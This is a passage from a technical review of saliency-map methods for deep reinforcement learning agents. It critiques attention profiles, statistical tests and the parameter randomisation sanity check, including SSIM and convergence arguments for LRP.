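The mismatch makes it less likely that the LRP weights create the difference between DQN and A2C in Breakout. Those weights depend on the agents' outputs, which mean different things in DQN and A2C. But DQN also favours the bricks under the other three methods, which stop at the 512-unit layer and don't use those weights.

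### Signs and normalisation

Taking absolute values, which Beylier and colleagues did for every method except LRP, can greatly increase a large region's share of the attention profile. Suppose half of 1,000 background pixels have a gradient of +0.01 and the other half have −0.01. The signed gradients add up to zero, but their absolute values add up to 10, as much as a four-pixel ball with a score of 2.5 on each pixel.

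Taking absolute values can still be reasonable. A ball with a bright centre and a dark rim could have large positive and negative gradients that cancel when summed, which would hide the ball even though the agent depends heavily on it. Absolute values prevent this but also count the background noise. Computing both versions would show whether a high background share consists mostly of small scores with mixed signs.

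How much each frame counts depends on how the maps are normalised. All frames count equally if every map is scaled to a total of 1, but if every map is scaled so that its brightest pixel is 1, a frame with a diffuse map counts more than one with a few bright points. Beylier and colleagues do not specify which scaling they used. In the LRP formula, the weights come from the output, so frames with a large output may count more unless a further step corrects for this. Two profiles can therefore differ partly because they give the same 50 frames different weights.

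### Settings, inputs and labels

Beylier and colleagues tested how much their settings matter by varying q from 10% to 100% and the number of frames from 5 to 200. They sampled 3,072 combinations and used a Sobol analysis, which divides the variation in a result among the settings that cause it. The number of frames affected the values in the profile, but the overall pattern was consistent even with few frames. They chose 50 frames to save computing time. This is reassuring about the LRP profile, but it does not address the mismatch between the two formulas, which remains even at q = 100% because LRP still weights the units by relevance.

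In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues compared their fixed set of frames with new frames collected at each measurement. The final profiles and the general course of training agreed, but the size of the changes in attention to the ball and the bricks differed at around 1 million training steps for DQN and 4 million for QR-DQN. A peak in the middle of training is therefore less certain than the profile at the end. Neither approach is clearly better, since new frames represent what the agent currently encounters, while fixed frames ensure that every measurement uses the same input.

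An object's size affects its share of saliency before the agent has learned anything. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Custom Pong and left the paddles unchanged, LRP gave the ball substantially more saliency at the start of training. An untrained network has no strategy, so this increase must come from the method, from the summing of saliency over pixels, or from how the network responds to larger shapes.

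Later differences are harder to interpret because object size also changes the game. Agents with the larger ball learned in about 2 million steps, compared with 3 million in the normal game and 5 million when every object was smaller. Saliency on the paddles fell during training for the agents with the larger ball, but rose slightly in the normal game. Beylier and colleagues think the agents with the larger ball may have relied more on tracking it, but acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a new strategy from a bias in LRP with this experiment.

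When the ball moved faster but the paddles kept their normal speed, the agent's own paddle gained saliency and eventually became more salient than the opponent's. Speed does not change how the objects look, so a size bias in the method cannot explain this shift. It more likely comes from what the agent learned. Both experiments used only LRP and averaged over three agents per setting.

Beylier and colleagues also tested the effect of colour by swapping the two balls' colours and training 20 new agents per version. The overall pattern stayed the same. This was a weak test, because the agent sees the game in greyscale. The usual conversion gives the nearly white ball a brightness of about 236 out of 255 and the yellow ball about 226. But such a small difference is unlikely to explain the agents' strong preference for one ball.

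Errors in the labels are another source of variation. Beylier and colleagues studied them in a task where the simulated user parks a remote-controlled car. Using one trained agent and 100 observations, they divided the image into objects at four levels of detail. The coarsest had four objects, including the car and the target, and the finest used every geometric part in the simulation. They then randomly changed labels, assigned objects to the background or enlarged their outlines. Missing objects affected coarse profiles most, since each object holds a large share of the attention. The finest profiles were more sensitive to wrong labels.

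This test did not compare saliency methods, though the size of the object outlines probably affects some methods more than others. A one-pixel border around a ball of 2 × 2 pixels increases its area from 4 to 16 pixels. This may add little to the ball's share of saliency under a method with sharp maps, but the share could rise several times if the method smears the ball's saliency over its surroundings. Repeating the cross-method comparison with slightly larger outlines would take little work and would test how much of the saliency attributed to the background belongs to nearby objects.

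### What the statistical tests add

To test whether profiles differ between groups of agents, Beylier and colleagues used ANOSIM (analysis of similarities). It measures the distance between every two profiles and ranks all these distances from smallest to largest. If r_between and r_within are the average ranks for pairs from different groups and from the same group, and n is the number of agents, then

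$$R = \frac{r_{\text{between}} - r_{\text{within}}}{n(n-1)/4}$$

R is 1 if every distance between groups exceeds every distance within a group, and about 0 if the groups make no difference. With LRP and 40 agents per game, R was 0.80 for Pong, 0.90 for Breakout, 0.88 for Space Invaders and 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man. For the two versions of Custom Pong with two balls, R was 0.97.

The p-value comes from shuffling the group labels and counting how often a shuffled R is at least as large as the real one. Beylier and colleagues shuffled 99 times, and the real arrangement is also counted, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. All their main tests gave exactly this value. Their figures mark the results as p < 0.01, which 99 shuffles cannot produce. The true p-values may well be below 0.01, but showing that would take more shuffles. Here, the large R values are better evidence that the groups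 are separated than the p-values are.

ANOSIM also does not show how the groups differ. One method could put DQN far above PPO on the bricks and another could put it far below, and both would give a high R. Finding separate groups with four methods is therefore weaker agreement than finding the same algorithm ahead on the same object. The Breakout result shows this stronger agreement for the bricks.

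Beylier and colleagues call their test of the button task a paired t-test, which compares matched pairs, but they describe two groups of ten separately trained agents. Their numbers fit an unpaired test, because a difference of 1.31 standard deviations between two groups of ten gives p = 0.009, whereas ten pairs with the same effect size would give about 0.003. The word "paired" is probably a slip, and it does not undermine the result.

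The inconclusive gradient result is only weak evidence that the two methods disagree. With just ten agents per group, a repeat with new agents would reach p < 0.01 only about half the time, even if the true difference were as large as the one under LRP. A direct test would check whether the difference between static and moving buttons differs between the two methods. Even clear agreement would have counted for less than agreement between unrelated methods, because Beylier and colleagues describe the gradient as the building block of LRP.

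### Does concentration on objects favour LRP?

LRP put little of its saliency on the background in Custom Pong, and Beylier and colleagues took this as support for using it as their main method. A low background share helps in practice because an attention profile compares named objects. If a method puts most of its saliency elsewhere, there is less to compare and the percentages may be noisier. Sharp maps also make it easier to tell two nearby objects apart.

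Concentration on objects does not show that the scores are faithful to the agent. A plain edge detector might concentrate on objects more than LRP does, without using the network. The LRP rules may also push relevance towards objects, because they distribute it in proportion to the activity of hidden units. If an empty part of the screen leaves those units inactive, it receives almost no relevance, regardless of what the agent has learned.

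The perturbation method, by contrast, almost inevitably puts saliency on the background, because each blur also affects neighbouring pixels. If an agent depends only on a ball of four pixels, and its response changes in proportion to the strength of the blur at the ball, only about 5% of the total saliency lands on the ball's own pixels. The other 95% lands on the pixels around it. A high background share then results from the blur's width and is not a finding about the agent.

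Masking whole objects avoids this problem. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* lists one such method, object saliency, among the four kinds of map behind the claims it surveys. Object saliency finds each object by template matching, masks it and measures the change in the Q-values. This gives one number per object, so there are no pixels to add up and the background gets no saliency. The method would still need its own choice of reference value, and it could not detect an agent's use of anything without a template.

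Saliency on empty screen may also be correct. An agent can use the absence of an object, for example by staying still because no shot is falling towards it. Mott and colleagues point out that perturbation maps cannot reveal decisions based on things missing from the frame, since blurring an empty area leaves it unchanged. A gradient map might mark such an area. A researcher who prefers the method that puts the least saliency on the background would then mark down the gradient map even though it is correct.

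Agents' saliency maps concentrate somewhat on visible objects even before training. Guo and colleagues compared agents' maps with human attention predicted from eye-tracking data, and found an average correlation of 0.170 before training and 0.320 after. They also found that the maps resembled simple image features, such as colour and brightness, more closely early in training than later. So a map can mark sensible places partly because something visible is there.

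The better argument for LRP is that its profiles change during training even though the frames stay the same, which could not happen if LRP only detected edges. Each score could still depend partly on the edges and partly on the network, however, and the changes over training do not measure how much comes from the edges. This is another reason to trust a difference between agents more than a single percentage.

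### Other comparisons on the same agents

Mott and colleagues compared an agent's built-in attention with perturbation saliency. Their agent has four attention heads, each with its own map of where it takes information from. They ran the agent on Ms. Pac-Man for more than 200 frames and computed perturbation maps for the last frame. The policy's saliency map corresponded to the map of one head, which covered the area around Pac-Man. The value's saliency map corresponded to that of another head, which covered areas further ahead along paths through the maze.

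The match is more than a general resemblance because different heads matched different outputs. However, the comparison uses one example frame, judged by eye, and having four heads to choose from makes a match easier to find. In a separate, more direct test of the attention maps, Mott and colleagues set all attention weights below a tenth of the largest to zero. The agent's scores in four games did not get noticeably worse, so the faint parts of those maps contributed little to play. This supports using the attention weights for this agent, but it does not validate the blurring method for agents without an attention layer.

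*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) made a broader comparison and found clearer disagreements. It applied six methods to several agents playing Breakout and Seaquest, always using the same game state. Three of the methods were plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes a convolutional layer, weights each of its feature maps by that map's average gradient, adds the maps together, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the frame. The other three methods combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, and two of them were new.

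In Breakout, guided backpropagation marked the ball and the gap at the top of the wall that the ball can break through, but it hardly marked the agent's paddle. Grad-CAM marked the ball and the paddle but not the gap. In Seaquest, guided backpropagation marked most of the features, while Grad-CAM missed the oxygen bar and the divers the agent had collected. Someone checking whether the agent had noticed its oxygen supply could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the method. This disagreement is more serious than a change from 20% to 40% because it concerns whether an object appears in the profile at all.

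The comparison by Rosynski and colleagues, like that of Beylier and colleagues, varied more than the method. Grad-CAM combined all the frames in the input, so its maps included earlier positions of the ball, while the gradient maps usually covered only the latest frame. Grad-CAM maps were also often inverted, with the important objects dark and their surroundings bright. Rosynski and colleagues judged these differences by eye and did not compute object shares. Their results show that the choice of method can hide an object from a viewer, but not how often it would change a measured profile.

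The researchers preferred guided backpropagation, partly because it had helped them find programming errors. One of their Seaquest agents scored more than 3,000 points despite two faults in the part of the network that estimates the value of a state. The faults were not apparent from the score, but the saliency maps for that part were strong and chaotic, which led the researchers to them. This is good evidence that the maps depend on the network to some extent, and exact percentages hardly matter when the maps are used to find errors.

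Rosynski and colleagues also rejected the claim that guided backpropagation works like an edge detector. Their best evidence comes from an agent that stayed at one depth in Seaquest and shot at whatever approached. Guided backpropagation marked a fish at that depth much more strongly than fish elsewhere, whereas an edge detector would have marked similar fish about equally. This is evidence against a pure edge detector, but not against a method that combines edges with some information from the network. The edge-detector claim was based on a test that replaces learned weights with random ones. Rosynski and colleagues list experiments that compare agents at different stages of training, but none that use this test.

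## Testing a method by randomising the network

The randomisation test, or model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), checks whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a saliency map for a trained image classifier, replaced the learned weights with random numbers and computed the map again. If the two maps are alike, the first is not evidence of anything the network learned. They based the test on a comparison with edge detectors, which find the outlines in a picture without using a neural network and so give the same output whatever network a researcher is studying.

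### The procedure and its verdicts

The main version works down from the output:

1. Compute the map with all the learned weights in place.
2. Give the output layer random weights and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and in fewer steps on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). They also randomised each layer on its own to find out which layers a map depends on, and the results were similar. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM produced the same maps however much of the network was random, so they failed.

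Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced part of that failure to a bug that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own runs, the maps still did not change when only the last layer was random. So the method does seem to ignore the later layers, but the claim that it ignores the whole network was too strong.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. It could only have memorised these labels, since its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have taken them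 for sensible explanations. This is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because a network that memorises digits still has to distinguish them and may well use their strokes to do it.

### What counts as similar

The result of the test depends on how the two maps are compared. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from lowest to highest score. They calculated it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values. For photographs they added SSIM (the structural similarity index), which compares local patterns, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. As a calibration, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure was about zero. This shows that not every pair of maps gets a high value. But two maps of the same photograph share its outlines, and noise has none,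 so the calibration doesn't show how high a value the outlines alone would produce.

The measures gave conflicting results for integrated gradients and gradient times input. After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, the bird was still visible in the map and the correlation of absolute scores remained high, but the signed correlation had fallen to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

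In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods...* that, for integrated gradients on MNIST, this similarity came from two choices in the analysis, one of which was taking absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation between the two networks' explanations dropped to zero.

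The other was counting pixels that always score zero. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and its reference value. If the reference image is black, every black pixel scores exactly zero whatever the network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black. If 80% of the pixels are tied at zero in both maps and the rest have random positive scores, the rank correlation is still about 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell sharply once the output layer was random, but it levelled off at about 0.4 because the scores in both maps were still multiplied by pixel brightness. They added that this does not show integrated gradients to be trustworthy, only that the experiment had not shown it to be untrustworthy.

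Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input. On an Inception network, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of the usual version. For a text classifier, removing the multiplication made little difference, and both versions changed with the weights. Word representations don't have outlines, and the researchers added up the scores over each word's dimensions, so positive and negative scores cancelled out. Results on images may therefore not hold for other inputs. In the motor tasks of Beylier and colleagues, for example, an agent gets joint angles and forces as well as images, and a method could pass the test on one kind of input and fail on the other.

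None of the four methods behind the attention profiles of Beylier and colleagues multiplies by the pixel's value in the last step, since their LRP version uses the w² rule there. But three of the profiles discard the signs of the scores by using absolute values, so the ball's share would not change if randomising the network only turned half of the ball's scores from positive to negative. A researcher who finds the profile stable would have to look at the signed maps before attributing the stability to the saliency method.

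Two measures can give very different results on the same maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the overlap between the top tenth of pixels in the new and original maps fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity between the two maps was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. The same problem affects attention profiles, which are short lists of positive numbers. If a profile changes from 60, 30 and 10% to 40, 35 and 25%, the cosine similarity is 0.93, even though the ball's share has fallen by a third, from 60 to 40%. Differences in percentage points are easier to interpret.

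### Why some rules ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and LRP both failed the randomisation test, along with most of the other methods they tried that replace the gradient with a custom backward rule. They also found a mathematical reason why LRP fails when it uses the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

This rule passes relevance from one layer to the next in proportion to the positive contributions. Each step is multiplication by a matrix Z with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass applies a product of such matrices to the relevance at the output. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left unit, the left unit's share is 70% after one layer, 58% after two and 50.5% after five. If it all starts on the right unit,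 the left unit's share is 30%, 42% and 49.5% after the same numbers of layers. By then the starting point makes almost no difference, because each layer mixes the relevance and no negative weight separates it again.

The theorem states this for any sequence of non-negative matrices that settles towards a limit, provided that no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The product then approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = cγᵀ. For any relevance v at the top,

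$$C v = c\,(\gamma^{\top} v) = \lambda c$$

where λ is a single number. Whatever v was, the map is c, and only its overall scale or sign can change. Normalising the map then removes the scale.

Sixt and colleagues used LRP to map an image classifier's outputs "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture of a cat and a dog, and the two maps were nearly identical. On 200 ImageNet images, the methods affected by the theorem or by similar convergence gave almost the same map for the correct output as for a randomly chosen one, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. If the same happened with an agent, the maps for "move up" and "move down" would be almost the same.

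*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already shown an LRP map of a bird that keeps the bird's structure after several blocks of the network are randomised. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that many custom rules hardly respond to changed weights, but argues that the existing theories cannot predict new behaviour. It proposes that these maps represent the input information that went into the decision, rather than scores of the inputs. If that is right, computing percentages from them is questionable.

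The form of LRP that reduces to the gradient times the input does not converge. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad use the true gradient, and perturbation saliency uses only the network's response, so these methods don't converge either.

### Does this apply to the h-profile?

The theorem covers both LRP rules that Beylier and colleagues used for the games, since the w² rule in the first layer also gives only non-negative fractions. It does not cover the α = 2, β = 1 rule that they used for the motor tasks, because that rule allows negative fractions. But Sixt and colleagues found that maps converged with that rule too.

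It is less clear how strong the effect is in an Atari agent, because the theorem describes what happens as the number of layers grows, and these agents have only five layers of weights. Five layers may be enough, however. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by starting with two random sets of relevance at the top of a network, passing both down and computing their cosine similarity along the way. In a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median similarity under the α = 1, β = 0 rule exceeded 0.999999.

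However, in convolutional layers the cosine similarity was computed separately at each position in the image. It therefore shows that relevance arriving at one position always splits among that position's channels in the same way, but not that each position always receives the same amount. An attention profile depends mostly on those amounts, because the ball and the paddle are in different places. The h-profile may therefore respond to the later layers more than the cosine similarity suggests.

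One could easily check whether the h-profile depends on the output layer by randomising only that layer in a trained agent and recomputing the profile on the same 50 frames. If the shares barely change, the profile describes the features that the lower layers extract and contains little information about which of them the agent acts on. Two agents with the same lower layers would then get nearly the same profile even if one followed the first ball and the other the second. The h-profile could still have separated the two-ball versions of Custom Pong as clearly as it did, because separately trained agents also differ in their lower layers.

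If the units' maps have converged to nearly the same distribution over the screen, that would also count against the idea that the h-profile gives the displayed score less saliency because it weights the 512 units. The weights can only matter if the maps differ. Computing the h-profile already produces a map for each selected unit, so comparing them requires no new maps.

### When an untrained network gives the right map

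Random weights do not make a network blind to the picture. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter w, a ReLU unit at each position and an output y that adds up all the units. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where a is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. In a flat area, all nine neighbouring units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of an object, some units are on and others off, and the gradient changes. The map therefore shows outlines, whatever the weights are.

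Suppose a game frame has an evenly grey background and the nine random weights add up to a negative number. All the units over the background are then off, so the gradient there is zero. Any saliency lies on the objects or right beside them, even though the network has learned nothing. The effect will be less tidy in real agents, which have many filters and several layers. Still, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that even SmoothGrad, which passes the test, becomes a noisy edge detector when the network is random, rather than producing pure noise.

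Yona and Greenfeld object to the test because the maps from a random network and a trained one can agree when both are correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond mainly to that digit, and a trained network should use it too. In that case, the similarity between the maps can't be used to judge the saliency method. ImageNet photographs could have the same problem, since most show a single object near the centre.

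They put the argument as a causal graph with four variables. T is the task, meaning the images together with the labels they should get. X is the image, M is the choice between the trained and the random model, and S is the saliency map. The map depends on the model and the image (M → S and X → S). The task determines what the trained model learned (T → M) and which images the researcher uses (T → X). Besides the direct arrow from M to S there is then a second connection, M ← T → X → S, which is called a back-door path. Along this path, M and S can be related even if the method ignores the model. The standard remedy is to hold the task fixed, compute the difference between the two maps, and average over tasks:

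$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here M_t is the model trained on task t and M′ is the random one. If the sum includes only the usual task, this is the original test. Yona and Greenfeld would include other tasks too, because the usual tasks are the ones where a random network may be right by accident.

The word "confounding" is arguably a little loose, because the researcher chooses between the trained and the random network regardless of the task. It would be more accurate to say that the effect of training on the map varies by task and happens to be small on MNIST. A sum of signed differences can also cancel. If training raises a pixel's score on one task and lowers it on another, Λ may be zero even though the method responds to training on both. Neither problem changes the practical advice, which is to run the test on tasks where a trained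 network should ignore something plainly visible.

Yona and Greenfeld constructed three such tasks and compared guided backpropagation with plain gradients on each.

- In the first, they deleted the bottom half of every second MNIST digit on average, and the network had to say whether an image was intact. An intact digit could belong to this task or to ordinary digit recognition. For guided backpropagation, the map from the ordinary network hardly differs from the random network's map, but the map from the new network differs clearly.
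- In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps marked the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
- In the third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from a group of five classes that determined the label and one from five irrelevant classes. An example is an espresso beside a baboon. They trained a ResNet18, a medium-sized image classifier, to a test accuracy of about 0.77, where guessing would give 0.2. Its maps marked only the espresso. A random ResNet18 and one that had not been trained on the pairs marked both pictures.

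Guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed on all three tasks. The second and third tasks are the most informative because the correct region is known, since a network can't classify the digit from the rectangle. But the researchers showed only example maps and did not measure similarity over a whole test set. They also tested only two saliency methods, and only on image classifiers, so their results concern the randomisation test rather than agents.

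The results also do not contradict Sixt and colleagues. Networks trained on different tasks can differ in every layer, so a method that uses only the early layers could pass all three tests without depending on the last layer. The results do undermine the use of the original test to rank guided backpropagation below plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method for explaining a model must depend on the model, but they worry that nearly every method passes when the test is done carefully, so the test no longer helps anyone choose between methods. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies the test to time series, concludes from this that one should not rely on the test alone. Researchers still use it as one check among others. For example, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs it on a new LRP variant by randomising the last three fully connected layers of an image classifier, and calls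 it a complementary diagnostic.

### Randomising an agent

Pong frames are more like MNIST images than the images of the espresso and the baboon. A frame contains a ball, two paddles and two scores on a flat background, and nearly everything in it is relevant to the game. An untrained network may highlight the same objects as a trained one, so a small change after randomisation would be poor evidence against a saliency method. In Custom Pong, the larger ball got more LRP saliency even before training, which shows that the starting profile depends on how the objects look.

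The two-ball versions of Custom Pong are a better setting, close to the digit-or-shape task, because the frames look the same and only the rewards differ. The order of the two balls followed the rewards under all four saliency methods. This is better evidence than a comparison with a random network, since every agent here is trained. The test is less clean than the digit-or-shape task, though, because an agent in the distractor version can still watch the second ball without being rewarded for it, and can also find the first ball's height by looking at the opponent's paddle. The correct shares are therefore unknown, even if the correct order is fairly plausible.

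The trajectories of Beylier and colleagues provide another randomisation test, in reverse order, because each starts with an untrained network and ends with a trained one. A pure edge detector would fail this test because its output depends only on the frames, which stay the same. In Breakout all four methods pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Passing is also weak evidence that the profile is correct. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass. So would a method that scored each pixel by how strongly the first layer's filters respond to it and ignored the rest of the network. Its scores would change during training as the filters changed, and they could easily differ between DQN and PPO agents. Plotted over time, they might look like a gradual shift of attention from the bricks to the ball, but they would not show how the agent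 chooses its actions.

The trajectory changes every layer at once, so it can't expose a method that ignores some of them. For this one needs the step-by-step version, and here the way the profiles are computed matters as much as the saliency method:

| Weights made random | LRP profile | Gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | Can change, perhaps very little | Cannot change |
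| Output layer and 512-unit layer | Can change | Can change |
| All layers, as before training | Changed in Breakout | Changed in Breakout |

The three alternative profiles stop at the 512-unit layer, so randomising the output layer would not change them, and they would fail the first step of the test. The same methods would respond if they were applied to the agent's output. The failure is a problem only if the profiles are meant to show what the agent acts on, rather than what influences the 512 units, because an agent with a random output layer plays at random but would keep exactly the same profile.

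Beylier and colleagues cite the test and its critics but did not run it layer by layer. Huber and colleagues ran it on Atari agents in 2022, for perturbation methods. Running it on Beylier's agents would take little computation, because they are already trained and the network has only five layers to randomise. Random networks differ from one another, so one would not be enough. With 20, a researcher could report how much saliency each object gets from the network's structure and the picture alone. If that baseline were 45% for the ball, a trained agent's 60% would look much less impressive. The change caused by randomising should also be larger than the usual difference between two agents trained in the same way. Even then, the size of the change would not measure faithfulness, because noisy maps change more easily than smooth ones, and starting from the output leaves the lower layers intact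 for most of the test.

The label test is harder to apply to an agent, because an agent has no labels. The nearest equivalent would be to shuffle the rewards. However, a classifier can memorise shuffled labels, whereas an agent whose rewards are unrelated to its actions may learn nothing. The hint-pixel test of Greydanus and colleagues avoids this problem, because both groups of agents learned to play and should differ only in their use of the hints.

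## Noise and layer order in the randomisation test, and two repairs

Guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than gradient methods when Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) randomised networks from the output down, but better when they hid parts of the input. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* reports both tests on three image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. To hide parts of a photograph, the researchers replaced the 30 most salient regions one by one with patches from a blurred copy, and measured how far the classifier's output fell. It fell much further for guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP than for plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

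The two tests may measure different things. But Adebayo and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues had treated a poor result under randomisation as a reason to reject a method. Binder and colleagues argue that it is not, because noisy maps get good scores and randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's response in place. Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek also co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and anyone can check them.

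### Why noisy maps score well

Researchers usually compare the maps from the trained and the randomised network with SSIM, and they count a low value as a pass. For matching patches of two maps A and B,

$$\text{SSIM} = L \cdot \frac{C + 2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{C + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}$$

where L compares the average scores of the two patches and is never larger than 1, C is a small constant, var is the variance of the scores in a patch, and cov is the covariance, which is positive if high scores in A tend to coincide with high scores in B. Identical patches have an SSIM of 1. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero, so the SSIM is at most

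$$\frac{C}{C + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}$$

For scores between 0 and 1, C is usually 0.0009. If both patches have a variance of 0.05, the bound is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. A method that filled its maps with random numbers would therefore pass the test almost perfectly, even though they contain no information about the network or the picture. Binder and colleagues prove that a method's expected SSIM can be closer to zero than this only if its two maps are negatively related.

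Adding noise to a map that doesn't depend on the network can also improve a method's score. For example, an edge detector produces the same pattern whatever the weights are, so its SSIM is 1 and it clearly fails the test. If the pattern has a variance of 0.01, adding independent noise with a variance of 0.04 to each map leaves the covariance at 0.01 but raises each variance to 0.05. The SSIM then falls to 0.0209/0.1009, or about 0.21, so the method looks fairly sensitive to the weights, though it still doesn't use them.

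Binder and colleagues think this is why gradient methods do so well, because gradients in deep ReLU networks fluctuate from pixel to pixel much as noise does. Unlike random numbers, a gradient's fluctuations come from the network's weights, so a gradient map that changes completely after randomisation does depend on them. But a low SSIM could come entirely from these pixel-to-pixel fluctuations, and then it would not show whether the visible pattern on the ball or the paddle depends on what the agent learned.

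Other measures have the same weakness. Spearman's rank correlation is zero for unrelated maps, which again counts as a perfect pass. Binder and colleagues also tried the mean squared difference, after scaling each map so that its average squared score was 1. Two unrelated maps whose scores average about zero then differ by 2. Gradients and integrated gradients came close to 2 in the experiments, so by this measure their maps before and after randomisation were about as different as two maps of noise.

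They chose that scaling because the original test divided each map by its largest score, which can depend on a single pixel. If one pixel's score rises tenfold and becomes the maximum, every other score may shrink to a tenth, making the whole map seem to have changed.

Noise affects attention profiles differently, because summing over an object averages much of it out. If a ball covers 4 pixels, a paddle 12 and a wall 400, a map of positive random numbers would give them about 1, 3 and 96% of the saliency on objects, in proportion to their areas. These shares would be about the same after randomisation, so a method that produces such maps would pass the test with SSIM but fail it on its profile.

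Noise can even make a good method's profile look less sensitive than it is. Suppose randomising an agent lowers the ball's true share from 60 to 20%. If noise adds as much saliency to the objects as the method itself does, the measured share falls from about 30 to 10%, a change of 20 points instead of 40. A researcher comparing profiles should therefore not assume that noisy methods have the advantage they have when the comparison uses SSIM.

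### What random top layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues' other argument concerns the network itself. They divide it into the lower layers φ, which keep their learned weights, and the upper layers g, which get random ones:

$$f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$$

If φ does not respond to a pixel, f cannot respond to it either, whatever weights g has. A faithful method must therefore give that pixel zero saliency before and after randomisation, so both maps will be empty at such pixels. The maps could differ there only if the method added saliency unrelated to the network.

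To illustrate this, they took VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, kept everything up to layer 12 and randomised the later layers five times. On three photographs, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick, and left a lake and a stretch of grass mostly unmarked. A map computed at layer 12, before the randomised layers, already had much of this structure. The LRP rules in this experiment allow negative contributions, unlike the h-profile's rule (α = 1, β = 0), so the maps are not direct evidence about the h-profile.

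Strongly active units also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose a unit in the next layer receives input from two groups of units, and every unit in the strong group is at least K times as active as any unit in the weak group. The weights are random, with a normal distribution around zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

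$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{number of weak units}}{\text{number of strong units}}}$$

For groups of equal size and K = 5, P is about 6%. If there are nine times as many weak units as strong ones, P rises to 17%. So if the ball strongly activates an agent's convolutional layers, it will probably still strongly affect the next layer when that layer's weights are random. The proof covers only one unit at a time, but Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activity of three trained classifiers and found they were low.

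Skip connections preserve even more of the signal because they carry it past one or more layers and add it to those layers' output, so part of it avoids the random weights. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, a classifier with skip connections, and found that its scores for all 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores. When they split an LRP map into two parts, the part that came through the skip connection hardly changed. The part that came through the random weights changed a lot but was too weak to alter the whole map much.

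The ResNet-34 result applies to randomising one layer while keeping all the others, not to the main version of the test, which randomises the output layer first and so immediately reduces a classifier's accuracy to chance. One can then no longer argue that the maps should stay similar because the network still behaves as before. That leaves the argument about φ, which concerns where in the picture the network can respond at all. The Atari networks of Beylier and colleagues have no skip connections, so only the φ argument and the one about strongly active units apply to them.

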